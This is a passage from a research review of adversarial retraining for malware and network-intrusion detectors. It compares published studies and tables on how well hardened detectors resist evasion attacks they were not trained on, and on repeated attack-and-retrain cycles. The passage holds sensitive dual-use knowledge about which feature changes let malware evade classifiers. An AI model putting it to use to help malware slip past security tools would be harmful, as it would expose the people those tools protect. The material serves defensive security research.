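Shortening the feature list doesn't make a detector robust by itself. Grosse and colleagues tried this as a separate defence, without retraining on adversarial examples, and generally made their networks easier to fool. When they kept only the features from the manifest, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. They explain that with fewer features, each has more influence on the verdict. The manifest was also the part of the app that their attacker could change.

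#### The data

Hardened detectors often did better on APIGraph, a collection of about 323,000 apps, than on DREBIN20, which has about 151,000. When Bostani and colleagues plotted the two collections, malware and benign apps lay further apart in APIGraph. APIGraph counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flag it, compared with four for DREBIN20, so it contains fewer borderline cases, which may have contributed to the wider separation.

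Attacks can succeed more often even when the classes are clearer. McFadden and colleagues repeated their attacks on unretrained detectors after raising the threshold for labelling a sample as malware from two antivirus detections to four. The detectors then missed 46.9% of the following year's ordinary malware, down from 63.8%, but the attack policy's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. The attacker had also used the cleaner data to train better surrogates, and the test included malware that some of the detectors had previously missed.

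#### The training settings

The defender also chooses what share of the training malware to alter. Bostani and colleagues varied this share from 10% to 100%. As it rose, neural networks often became more robust and lost little performance on clean data. The linear model also became more robust, but its F1 score on clean data fell markedly.

Bostani and colleagues present this as a challenge to Lucas and colleagues, who found that most of the benefit came early in training. But both findings can be true, because the two experiments varied different things. In Lucas and colleagues' training, half of every batch was adversarial, so more batches meant longer training at the same share of adversarial examples.

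Allowing larger changes during training was less dependable. On the 10,000 DREBIN features, very large limits, from 100 to 800 changed features, had little effect or made matters worse. Even small adjustments to the limit could have erratic effects. A decision tree hardened with PGD had a robust accuracy of 58.1% when the attack could change 50 features, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60, while the accuracy of the neural network and the linear model barely changed. Bostani and colleagues recommend that studies of this size fix the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. That makes a result reproducible, but only repeated runs with different seeds can show whether a swing like this is due to chance.

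Hardening detectors with more misleading examples didn't reliably make them more robust. Detectors misclassify PGD examples with high confidence and JSMA examples with less. Of 240 detectors hardened with JSMA, exactly half were more robust than their counterparts hardened with PGD.

Whether training changed the same features as the later attack mattered more. A neural network trained on the greedy attack reached 63.6% robustness against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The same kind of network trained on JSMA, whose examples might not correspond to any real app, reached 59.3% and 48.4%. In several cases where hardening carried over from one attack to another, Bostani and colleagues counted how often each feature changed during training and during the attack, and the two sets of features overlapped heavily. This fits McFadden and colleagues' explanation, since more varied examples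 will usually change more of the features that an attacker might use.

One result seems to contradict this. After DeepDrebin, a network of much the same design, was trained on greedy examples, the learned policy's attack success rate against it was only 12.1%. This is probably because both attacks in that experiment used the same pieces of code, whereas EvadeDroid and the greedy attack in Rubik made different kinds of changes.

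Realistic examples had a clearer advantage on clean data, as the last column of the table shows. Lucas and colleagues saw the same with MalConv. They overwrote the most influential bytes of files without keeping the programs working. Training on these files gave some protection against all three attacks, but detection of ordinary malware fell from 96% to 86%. But realistic examples take longer to make. Even with the effect of each change on the features computed in advance, the greedy attack took about a second per example, compared with at most 0.09 seconds for PGD and JSMA. At that rate, one pass through the training data could take 15 hours.

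### When the features cannot separate the classes

Retraining a detector on altered malware can work only if some setting of its parameters separates that malware from benign files. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) describes a case where there may be no such setting. Flash was a format for animation and video on web pages, and attackers used Flash files to deliver malicious code. Detectors classified Flash files using features of their structure and bytecode, the compiled instructions inside them. Slight changes to a malicious file were enough to evade these detectors, and retraining on the altered files did not always help. According to the paper, this is because the altered files' features can become indistinguishable from those of benign files.

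The earlier two-feature example shows why more training can't solve this. Suppose an attacker could turn the malicious sample (0.7, 0.8) into (0.3, 0.2), which is also one of the benign samples. A detector that reads only *u* and *v* must give both the same verdict, whatever its weights and threshold. If 70 benign files and 30 altered malicious ones have identical features, the detector can either flag them all and raise 70 false alarms, or pass them all and miss 30 attacks. Training on more of the altered files may change which of these it does, but it will still make one kind of error or the other.

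The chance of such a match depends on what the detector reads and what the attacker can remove. The Android attacks in McFadden and colleagues' experiments only add code, so the malware keeps all its original features. An altered app can match a benign one only if the benign app has all those features too. MalConv reads the bytes themselves, so an altered program would have to match a benign one in every byte the network sees. MalConv's collapse after training on large Kreuk changes is therefore more likely to be a failure of training than a limit of the input. Where the feature lists do coincide, as they may for Flash files, the defender first has to add a feature that still differs between the altered malware and the benign files.

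## Does retraining protect against kinds of attack it did not include?

Retraining sometimes protects against kinds of attack it did not include. A detector retrained on one attack often resists another that changes the same features in the same direction. It tends to fail when the new attack changes features that the first attack left unchanged, even if both attacks use the same search method.

### Six networks and five attacks

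In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of whether retraining protects against attacks it did not include. They represented each Windows program by 22,761 binary features, one for each Windows function that appeared in their data. The attacker could switch features on but not off. They trained one neural network on clean data and five more on adversarial examples, each with a different attack.

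Four of the attacks follow the gradient. dFGSM and rFGSM take 50 small FGSM steps and then round every feature to 0 or 1, dFGSM at a fixed cut-off and rFGSM at random ones. At each step, BGA switches on several influential features and BCA switches on one. The fifth attack is by Grosse and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of altered malware that each network missed. The last column shows roughly how many distinct versions of each malware file the network saw during training.

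| Network trained on | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse and colleagues' attack | Versions per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 | 1.0 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 | 2.6 |
| rFGSM | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| BGA | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 | 3.5 |
| BCA | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 | 1.0 |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 1.6 |

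Each hardened network resisted the attack it was trained on, which barely raised its miss rate above that for unaltered malware (between 5.7% and 14.0%). Examples from other attacks often evaded detection far more. The network trained on BCA missed 7.9% of BCA examples but more than 90% of the examples from the other attacks, against which it was hardly more robust than the network trained on clean data. Al-Dujaili and colleagues name rFGSM as the only training method that did not do badly against any attack, although the rFGSM network still missed 35% of the examples made with Grosse and colleagues' attack.

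The number of versions seen in training partly explains the differences. Averaged over the five attacks, the miss rate falls with each increase in the number of versions, from 79% for the BCA network to 12% for the rFGSM network. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, and the count does not show where the versions lie relative to benign files. The rFGSM network also flagged 11.8% of benign files, compared with 8.2% for the network trained on clean data, so part of its resistance may come from flagging more files in general.

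An attack that works on one dataset can fail on another. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, tried the same four gradient attacks on an unhardened network for Android malware. BGA, which had fooled Al-Dujaili and colleagues' unhardened network 99.7% of the time, had no effect on the Android network, which missed 5.6% of malware with or without it. A hardened detector's resistance to an attack left out of retraining is therefore evidence of transfer only if the attack works on the same detector before hardening.

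### Training on impossible examples

All five of those attacks were allowed to make the same changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues studied a larger difference between training and test attacks, asking whether training on PGD's examples, which break the rules of real traffic and programs, protects a detector against attacks that follow those rules.

Retraining protected three neural-network botnet detectors against a kind of attack it did not include. Besides the versions trained on FENCE examples, described earlier, a copy of each detector was trained on PGD examples with the same limit on the total change. These copies were then attacked with FENCE too.

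| Botnet | Robust accuracy against FENCE before hardening | After training on PGD | After training on FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |

Neris is the clearest case. The Rbot result is weak evidence about useful detectors, because that detector's area under the ROC curve on clean data was 63.52, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection 100. PGD training did have advantages over FENCE training. Each example took 0.12 seconds to make instead of 0.95, and performance on clean data fell less. For Virut, the area under the curve fell from 79.96 to 78.75 with PGD and to 71.91 with FENCE.

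The same idea failed for Windows malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained their random forest on 1,500 files altered by AIMED. They also retrained it on the features of the same files, altered by PGD or by MoEvA2. MoEvA2 is a genetic search over feature values that obeys known rules about Windows files, for example that the number of listed imports can't exceed the recorded total. They also ran MoEvA2 without these rules.

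| Forest retrained on | Training examples that obey the known rules | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| Clean files only | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

MoEvA2's examples satisfied every rule the researchers had written down, but training on them was no better than training on impossible ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues also raised the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 for the three feature-space attacks, but robust accuracy against AIMED did not change. This is unfortunate for defenders, because PGD examples are much faster to make than AIMED's.

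### The direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing what the attacks do to the same samples. Write *a* and *b* for the changes that two attacks make to a sample's list of features. Their cosine similarity is:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The cosine similarity between the changes two attacks make to a sample is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their sizes. In the earlier two-feature example, an attack that lowers *v* by 0.5 makes the change (0, −0.5). An attack that also lowers *u* by 0.3 makes the change (−0.3, −0.5), and the similarity between the two changes is 0.86. An attack that lowers only *u* has a similarity of 0 to one that lowers only *v*.

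They measure size separately and call it aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = distance from the original to the altered sample / distance from the original to the nearest benign sample that the detector classifies correctly

A value of 1 means the attack moved the malware as far as the nearest such benign sample. The table compares each training attack with the realistic attack used in the test. It includes two text classifiers from the same paper. Dyrmishi and colleagues fine-tuned these classifiers on misspelled words and attacked them with synonyms.

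| Data and training attack | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, training attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Gain in robust accuracy, in points | Gain from training on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris, PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut, PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Rbot, PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Windows malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 0.6 | 19.0 |
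| Windows malware, MoEvA2 with rules | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | −0.5 | 19.0 |
| Film reviews, misspellings | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 3.9 | 12.2 |
| Offensive tweets, misspellings | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 7.6 | 31.7 |

On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE pushed samples in nearly the same direction. PGD changed every feature it could, most of them slightly, while FENCE left most features unchanged. But on the Neris data, both attacks made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. A network that learned from PGD examples to rely less on that number would also be harder to fool with FENCE.

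On the Windows data, the directions had much less in common. AIMED made far larger changes than MoEvA2 and changed 266 features in every file, many of them concerning the functions a program imports. MoEvA2 changed only features that count byte values, probably because the rules for those are easiest to satisfy.

The size of the changes is weaker evidence than their direction. FENCE's changes to the Neris data were about four times as large as PGD's, and the training still carried over completely. AIMED's average of 42.26 may come from a few extreme files. The paper gives a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED, but the two are probably swapped, because MoEvA2's mean of 0.02 makes a standard deviation of 629.34 impossible with so few examples.

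The two experiments differed in their training as well as their data. The botnet networks trained continually on examples made against themselves. The random forest had one round of retraining, and its PGD examples came from a separate neural network, because a forest has no gradient for PGD to follow. Some of those examples may never have fooled the forest. That can't be the whole explanation, since MoEvA2 needs no gradient and did no better.

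Results from text classifiers show that similarity in the direction and size of changes is not enough to ensure that protection carries over from one attack to another. Misspellings and synonyms matched as closely in both respects as PGD and FENCE did, yet training on misspellings gave less than a third of the gain from training on synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the misspelled examples lay close together, while the synonym examples were more spread out, by 72% for positive film reviews. This agrees with Al-Dujaili and colleagues' finding that networks do better against unfamiliar attacks when trained on more distinct versions of each file.

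### Changes to behaviour and structure

Protection fails to transfer to other kinds of attack even more clearly in detectors that monitor running programs. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a model from the pipeline of a commercial antivirus product. The model's input is a report of what a program did in an isolated machine, including the files it opened, the registry keys it changed and the commands it ran.

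Their method, AutoRobust, trains an agent by reinforcement learning to add or replace entries in these reports, but only in ways a working program could produce. For example, the agent could add the name of a system function but not replace one, because replacing it might break the malware. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers added the altered reports to the training data and retrained the model. For comparison, they hardened another copy with gradient-based examples. They then trained a new agent from scratch against each finished model and tested it on malware held back from training.

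| Model | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Hardened on gradient-based examples | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Hardened with AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Gradient-based training therefore left most attacks successful. It helped even less with a second model, which had to name the malware family. The attack on that model succeeded at least 99.5% of the time after gradient-based training and at most 0.5% of the time after AutoRobust. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain that gradient-based examples often correspond to no real program, so the model learns to resist attacks that cannot occur.

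The near-zero evasion rates apply only to the changes on the agent's list. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues formalize this limit by calling a model *p*-robust to a set of changes if the best possible sequence of those changes evades it with probability 1 − *p*. A different set needs a new test. A trained agent may also fail to find the best sequence, so the true risk can be higher than the measured rate. Their malware came from only three families, so it was less varied than what the model would meet in use.

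AutoRobust also trained without altered programs, using altered reports instead. The researchers estimated that altering real programs and running each one for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years per training session, while altering the reports took 45 hours. They separately confirmed on a handful of programs that the changes were possible. Hardening therefore doesn't require working malware, as long as the altered features match changes an attacker can make.

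Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found an equally sharp difference on Android. One of the detectors they tested, MaMaDroid, models how control passes between the parts of an app. Two attacks that moved code to other parts of the app evaded it every time. Retraining on either of two feature-space attacks, a guided search or random noise, left robust accuracy at 0%. Retraining on the code-moving attacks themselves raised it to 77% against one and 96% against the other. Moving code lowers some of MaMaDroid's features and raises others by related amounts, whereas the feature-space attacks changed feature values without accounting for that relationship.

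### Two attacks on a detector that adapts

Training on realistic changes has so far looked like the safer choice, but it can also leave a detector unable to catch some attacks. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, where they studied AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed for drift. AdvDA converts each program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. At each monthly update, it trains on labelled files from an earlier period and 500 labelled files from the current month, and learns to represent both groups similarly. The old malware dated from March to May 2024, and the tests ran from August to December.

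Li and colleagues fine-tuned the updated detector on examples from one of two attacks, PGD or MalGuise. PGD slightly changes the values of all the image's pixels and requires full knowledge of the detector. MalGuise edits the program itself without changing what it does, and uses only the detector's score. The researchers altered either only the new files or both the new and old files. The table gives averages over five monthly updates and three false-alarm settings. In both training and testing, PGD could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

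| Training attack | Altered files | PGD success | MalGuise success | Ordinary malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD | New | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| PGD | New and old | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise | New | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise | New and old | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Each kind of training worked against its own attack but not against the other. PGD evaded the MalGuise-trained detectors every time. MalGuise's success rate against the six PGD-trained versions ranged from 10.2% to 15.0%, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. These differences are small compared with the variation from month to month.

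The low starting rate of 12.9% left limited room for PGD training to help, although MalGuise training did reduce it. Li and colleagues checked that their copy of MalGuise worked by running it against MalConv, which reads raw bytes, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They suggest that AdvDA resists MalGuise because the attack changes only small areas of the image, while the network mostly responds to larger patterns. They did not measure cosine similarity, but it is probably low between PGD's slight changes to every pixel and MalGuise's concentrated changes to a few areas.

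Even against the attack used in retraining, detectors were much less robust when the attacker could make larger changes. Detectors trained with PGD on both old and new files, with a limit of 2 brightness levels per pixel, let through 3.2% of PGD examples made with that limit. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, 75.9% got through.

These rates cover only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before it was altered, between 54 and 541 files per test. The weakest version largely determined which files qualified, so the test set is skewed towards malware that is easy to recognise. Attacks on other malware might succeed more often.

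Altering the old files, or source data, was essential to the defence against PGD but helped little against MalGuise. Against PGD, it cut the attack's success rate from 79.5% to 12.1% and lowered ordinary detection by about one point. Against MalGuise, it cut the success rate by only two points, while detection of ordinary malware fell from 70.3% for the undefended detector to 31.3%. An update also took 76.8 times as long as without any defence. Attacking the old files took 17.66 of the 18.40 hours, even with 30 parallel workers.

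Li and colleagues attribute this to MalGuise tailoring each edit to one particular program, which makes edits to old malware a poor guide to how the attack will change new malware. The altered old files also replaced clean ones in the training data. No version kept both, so it is unclear how much of the fall in detection came from the altered files and how much from losing the clean ones.

### The same attack with new modifications

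PGD and MalGuise differ in almost every way, including what they may change, how they search and what the attacker knows. McFadden and colleagues varied only the permitted changes. In the fifteen-round experiments described earlier, the defender and the attacker had the same pieces of benign code. In a further test, the researchers hardened the seven detectors using only half of the pieces. They then attacked the detectors six times, first with that half and then with another tenth of the full set added each time. The attacker knew everything about the detector.

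| Detectors hardened on | Learned policy, same half of the pieces | Learned policy, all pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The learned policy | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| APG, the greedy attack | 49.5% | 96.1% |

The detectors that had stopped more than nine in ten attacks stopped fewer than one in ten when the attacks used pieces withheld from training. The attack used the same kind of search as before, and the withheld pieces were of the same general type as those in training. A likely reason is that each piece switches on its own small group of features, and the detector may still treat the withheld pieces' features as signs of a harmless app.

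Attacks that used a different search method but familiar pieces were much less successful. APG succeeded only 14.6% of the time against the policy-trained detectors when attacker and defender had the same half of the pieces. For those detectors, the pieces an attacker could add to an app mattered far more than the method of choosing them.

However, having the right pieces available in training did not guarantee protection. The APG-trained detectors had access to the same half as the others, but the learned policy still evaded them 49.5% of the time, probably because APG's examples vary so little. Policy training stayed ahead at every stage, but its lead shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 5 as the attacker's options grew.

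### When robustness does carry over

In other experiments, Berger and colleagues found several cases of transfer between attacks on real apps. They retrained the linear DREBIN detector on altered versions of just 40 malicious apps and tested it on 100 others. Two of the attacks disguised parts of the code, and two concealed permission requests in the manifest. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

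| Attack in the test | Not retrained | Retrained on disguised code items | Retrained on encrypted strings | Retrained on all permissions concealed | Retrained on some permissions concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised code items | 65 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 94 |
| Encrypted strings | 80 | 84 | 90 | 89 | 91 |
| All permissions concealed | 42 | 75 | 51 | 88 | 87 |
| Some permissions concealed | 47 | 71 | 47 | 89 | 88 |

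Training on one permission attack protected against the other as well as training directly on the other did. Training on encrypted strings gave little protection against concealed permissions. Training on disguised code items helped more, perhaps because that attack also writes to the manifest. Berger and colleagues attribute some of the success to randomness, because an attack that conceals a different random selection each time gives the detector more varied examples. Training on randomly concealed permissions gave the best or nearly the best result in every row.

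They repeated the experiment with a neural network that used the same features. Retraining on either code attack lowered its robust accuracy against concealed permissions by 5 to 7 points, so retraining against one attack may make a detector more vulnerable to another. But the test set had only 100 apps, so the drop amounts to five to seven more misses. The paper also gives two figures for the network's robust accuracy against concealed permissions after training on that same attack, 88% in the text and 77% in the table. The possible harm is therefore much less certain than the linear detector's large gains.

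The successful transfers have two conditions in common. The first is that the attack used in training and the later attack changed some of the same features that matter to the detector. PGD and FENCE both relied on the bytes sent from port 443, and Berger and colleagues' two permission attacks both altered the manifest. Training on PGD failed against AIMED, and training on feature-space noise failed against moved code, because the later attacks relied on changes that were absent from the training examples. Whether the training examples were realistic mattered less in itself, since protection transferred from PGD's impossible botnet traffic but not from MoEvA2's rule-abiding feature lists.

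The training examples must also cover enough of the combinations open to the attacker, and include large enough changes. Inadequate coverage is why BCA training failed against the other gradient attacks, APG training failed against the learned policy, and PGD training with a small limit failed against PGD with a larger one. Coverage can quickly become inadequate even when the attack method stays the same. In the capability test, the attacker needed only more benign code to copy to defeat the hardened detectors.

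Before retraining, a defender can check how much two attacks overlap by comparing which features each one changes and in which direction, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did. This requires examples of the attack the defender expects to face, so it cannot be done for an attack nobody has seen. A high score on every known attack does not show how often an unseen one would succeed.

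## What happens when the attacker attacks the retrained detector?

A retrained detector may catch every adversarial example in its test set and still miss nearly all the new ones an attacker makes against it. In a 2017 malware experiment, retraining the detector raised detection to 100%, but detection fell to 0% once the attacker retrained too. Later results are more mixed, and some retrained detectors have withstood such attacks.

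### Old examples and new examples

After retraining, a tester can reuse adversarial examples made against the original detector, or run the same attack again with the retrained detector as its target. If *A*(*θ*) again stands for the examples that an attack finds against a detector with parameters *θ*, the two tests are:

- Old examples: run *θ*(retrained) on *A*(*θ*(clean)).
- New examples: run *θ*(retrained) on *A*(*θ*(retrained)).

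The two tests use the same attack method and differ only in its target. Examples held back from training are still old examples, because they were generated against the original detector.

Papers often give a single figure for robustness after retraining, but its meaning depends on which adversarial examples were used in the test. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* describes a detector for in-vehicle networks whose recall fell to 2% under gradient attacks and returned to about 98% after retraining. A recovery like that would show that the attack had largely stopped working if it was measured on new examples made against the retrained detector, but if the examples were made before retraining, it would show only that the detector had learned to recognise them.

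A retrained detector can do well on old adversarial examples by learning the attack's traces. Suppose an attack always disguises malware by adding calls to the same three harmless functions, and hardly any benign program calls all three. The detector can then catch every old example by flagging any program that calls all three. The weakness that let the attack work may remain, and an attacker who adds calls to three other functions could evade the detector.

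*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined an image-recognition method that seemed able to detect adversarial examples among handwritten digits. The method worked because border pixels in ordinary digit images are nearly always 0, while typical attacks gave them small positive values. On colour photographs, it found no difference between ordinary and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner then made adversarial digits without the positive border values, and the method missed them.

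### Retraining the attack

Hu and Tan (2017) ran both tests on malware detectors in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. Their attack, MalGAN, worked on lists of 160 features, each recording whether a program calls a particular system function. It could switch features on but not off. The attacker knew which features the detector used and could see its verdicts, but knew nothing else about the model.

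MalGAN consists of two neural networks, a generator and a substitute detector. The generator takes a malware sample's features and some random numbers, and outputs which features to add. The substitute is trained to reproduce the real detector's classifications, which provides a gradient for training the generator even when the real detector is a random forest.

Before any retraining, the forest caught 95.38% of the unaltered malware in the test set and 0.19% of the adversarial examples. Hu and Tan then retrained it on adversarial examples, and it caught 100% of them. When they retrained the generator against the new forest, detection dropped to 0% within one epoch, although the generator had needed about 40 the first time. They alternated the two steps ten times, with the same result each time.

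Hu and Tan attribute this to how MalGAN produces its examples. The generator's weights determine which combinations of features appear. A retrained forest learns the current combinations, but retraining the generator changes its weights and produces others. They add that an antivirus company has to collect and label enough altered malware before it can retrain, while the attacker can start retraining the generator as soon as the company releases the update.

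The experiment favored the attacker, who could query the detector throughout training and add any number of features. Hu and Tan altered feature lists and did not build working programs. They do not report the retrained forest's false-alarm rate or say whether they kept examples from earlier rounds in its training data. If they dropped those examples, the generator could have evaded the forest by reusing earlier feature changes.

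Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, repeated the test with five classifiers and three generators. Their own generator, Mal-D2GAN, trains against an additional network that learns to tell generated malware from benign programs. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples each classifier caught before any retraining and after both the classifier and the generator had retrained. When only the classifiers had retrained, each caught 100% of the old examples.

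| Classifier | Mal-D2GAN, before | Mal-D2GAN, after | Mal-LSGAN, before | Mal-LSGAN, after | MalGAN, before | MalGAN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.38 | 0.29 | 20.59 | 100 | 31.80 | 16.96 |
| Decision tree | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 20.07 | 6.33 | 36.90 |
| AdaBoost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.99 | 14.37 | 15.93 | 20.72 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.18 | 0.00 | 14.07 | 100 | 51.33 | 43.61 |
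| Nearest neighbour | 0.16 | 14.66 | 0.95 | 11.14 | 61.31 | 87.29 |

Against Mal-D2GAN, detection fell from 100% to between 0% and 14.66%, and only the nearest-neighbour classifier ended up detecting noticeably more than it had at the start. Retraining sometimes had a lasting effect against the two older generators. The random forest and gradient boosting still caught every example from Mal-LSGAN, and the nearest-neighbour classifier caught 87.29% of MalGAN's. But the random forest ended up catching fewer MalGAN examples than it had before either side retrained.

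These exceptions may be due more to weak generators than to robust classifiers. Hoang and colleagues allowed 5 epochs for retraining, compared with 20 for the first training. Their copy of MalGAN was also much weaker than Hu and Tan's from the start, since the original forest caught 31.80% of its examples instead of 0.19%. Mal-D2GAN evaded a retrained random forest with the same kind of changes that Mal-LSGAN could make, but that was a different forest, retrained on different examples, so the comparison is not conclusive. Training Mal-LSGAN for longer would help to show whether its forest was robust.

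Hoang and colleagues also cite AAGAN, an Android attack that fooled detectors 99% of the time at first and 89% of the time after five rounds of retraining.

### A separate class for adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, thought defenders could escape this arms race. They reasoned that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the training data, because otherwise the model would classify them correctly. They therefore trained models with an extra class for adversarial examples, using handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. On two of the three datasets, the extra class caught more than 80% of adversarial examples. On the third it caught few, but attackers had to make much larger changes to fool the model. In a footnote, they acknowledged that attacks based on optimisation can defeat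 the method.

Carlini and Wagner retrained a digit classifier with an extra "adversarial" class, using adversarial examples from their own optimisation-based attack. They then attacked the original network to make new adversarial examples from test images, and ran the retrained network on them. It put 98.5% of them in the "adversarial" class and classified half of the rest correctly.

When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained network, it succeeded every time. The changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average than those needed against the original network. The attacker did not need access to the retrained network. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one network with the extra class on each half, and attacked one of them. The resulting images fooled the other 98% of the time.

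The extra "adversarial" class fails because an attack can avoid it like any other class. An ordinary attack raises the score of the class the attacker wants until it exceeds all the others, and the extra class adds one more score to exceed. The network was trained on examples from an attack that had no such class to avoid, so it learned little about examples that do avoid it.

On colour photographs, the network did poorly even on old examples, and could catch 70% of them only by wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary images. In all, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods from seven papers. One of the methods still caught 60% of adversarial examples in their first attempt to evade it, so a good score on new examples may only mean that the attack was weak.

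Intrusion detectors with an extra class, such as Alatawi's three-class models, could have the same weakness. To evade them, an attacker would have to make "normal" score higher than both "attack" and "adversarial". But Carlini and Wagner tested only images, where an attacker can slightly change any pixel. Only some features of network traffic can be changed, so evasion could be harder. Decision trees alone would not prevent evasion, since MalGAN also defeated a random forest. Until someone attacks the three-class detectors directly, their low attack success rates apply only to old examples.

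### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) warns that a defence trained on static adversarial patterns may fail as attacks evolve. One response is to retrain in rounds, with a new attack on each version of the detector. Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries*, automated this for intrusion detectors. Each cycle has four steps:

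1. Train an attacker by reinforcement learning against the current detector. The attacker sees the detector's score and can adjust each flow's features up to ten times.
2. Collect the altered flows that evade detection. An optional anomaly detector, trained only on benign traffic, screens them first.
3. Fine-tune the detector on the original training data, the collected flows and some extra benign traffic.
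4. Test the new version on validation data and on a separate set of adversarial flows. It replaces the current detector only if F1 rises and the false-alarm rate stays within bounds.

The last step guards against an update that does more harm than good. Ioannou and colleagues ran two full cycles for one combination of attacker, anomaly detector and neural network, and trained a new attacker from scratch for the second.

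| Cycle | F1 on test data before the attack | F1 under the new attack | F1 on test data after retraining | Training episodes for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0000 | 0.9997 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.3100 | 0.9998 | 1,200 |

The near-perfect scores after retraining come from the original test data, which contain no flows from these attackers. In the second cycle, when a new attacker faced the detector after one round of hardening, the detector's F1 was 0.31. If false alarms were as rare as in the other attack tests, the detector caught only about 18% of the altered flows, although hardening had made the attacker train 2.4 times as long.

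Ioannou and colleagues did not show that the rounds converged, meaning that new attacks stopped making progress against the detector, because they report no third attack on the version from the second cycle. The second attacker had also shifted to smaller changes and more queries, which were harder to detect with the anomaly detector. The study leaves open whether the improvement would continue, and whether an attacker who keeps learning from one cycle to the next could overcome the defence.

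There are also reasons to doubt the details. The malicious flows in Ioannou and colleagues' main dataset were botnet traffic that other learned attacks had already altered, so the detectors never had to recognise ordinary attacks. In several tests, the unhardened detectors missed 87,055 altered flows, one fewer than the number of malicious flows in the training set. This suggests that the attacks started from training data, although the researchers describe the flows as unseen.

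The promotion rule may not have worked as intended either. For two of the anomaly detectors, average F1 was 0.20 lower and average accuracy 0.0092 lower after hardening against the strongest attacker than after hardening without a screen. We would expect these differences if one detector in five had stopped flagging anything. The rule should have rejected such a detector, unless the averages include versions it never checked.

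Each further round of retraining may bring a smaller gain. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) ran four rounds with classifiers that identify applications from encrypted traffic. The attack's success rate fell from 82.4% to 43.5%, dropping by 19.6, 10.4, 5.6 and then 3.3 points.

The malware detectors hardened over fifteen rounds in AutoRobust and REPLICANT held up better against new attacks, as long as the attacker could make only the changes available in training. The training data may also have helped. REPLICANT kept the examples from every earlier round in its training data, while Wu and colleagues retrained their classifier on only the latest round's altered traffic, which could make it worse at detecting traffic altered in earlier rounds.

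## What does retraining do to ordinary detection and to performance over time?

Most samples a detector processes in daily use are clean. Retraining can change how it classifies them, but test-time exposure can't, because it doesn't change the detector's parameters.

Adversarial retraining usually lowers performance on clean data immediately. The loss is large for a few kinds of detector and close to zero for others. In one long experiment, hardened detectors did slightly better on average than unhardened ones over the following years. Later updates are the bigger risk, because retraining a hardened detector on clean data alone can undo part of its hardening.

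### How retraining can lower clean performance

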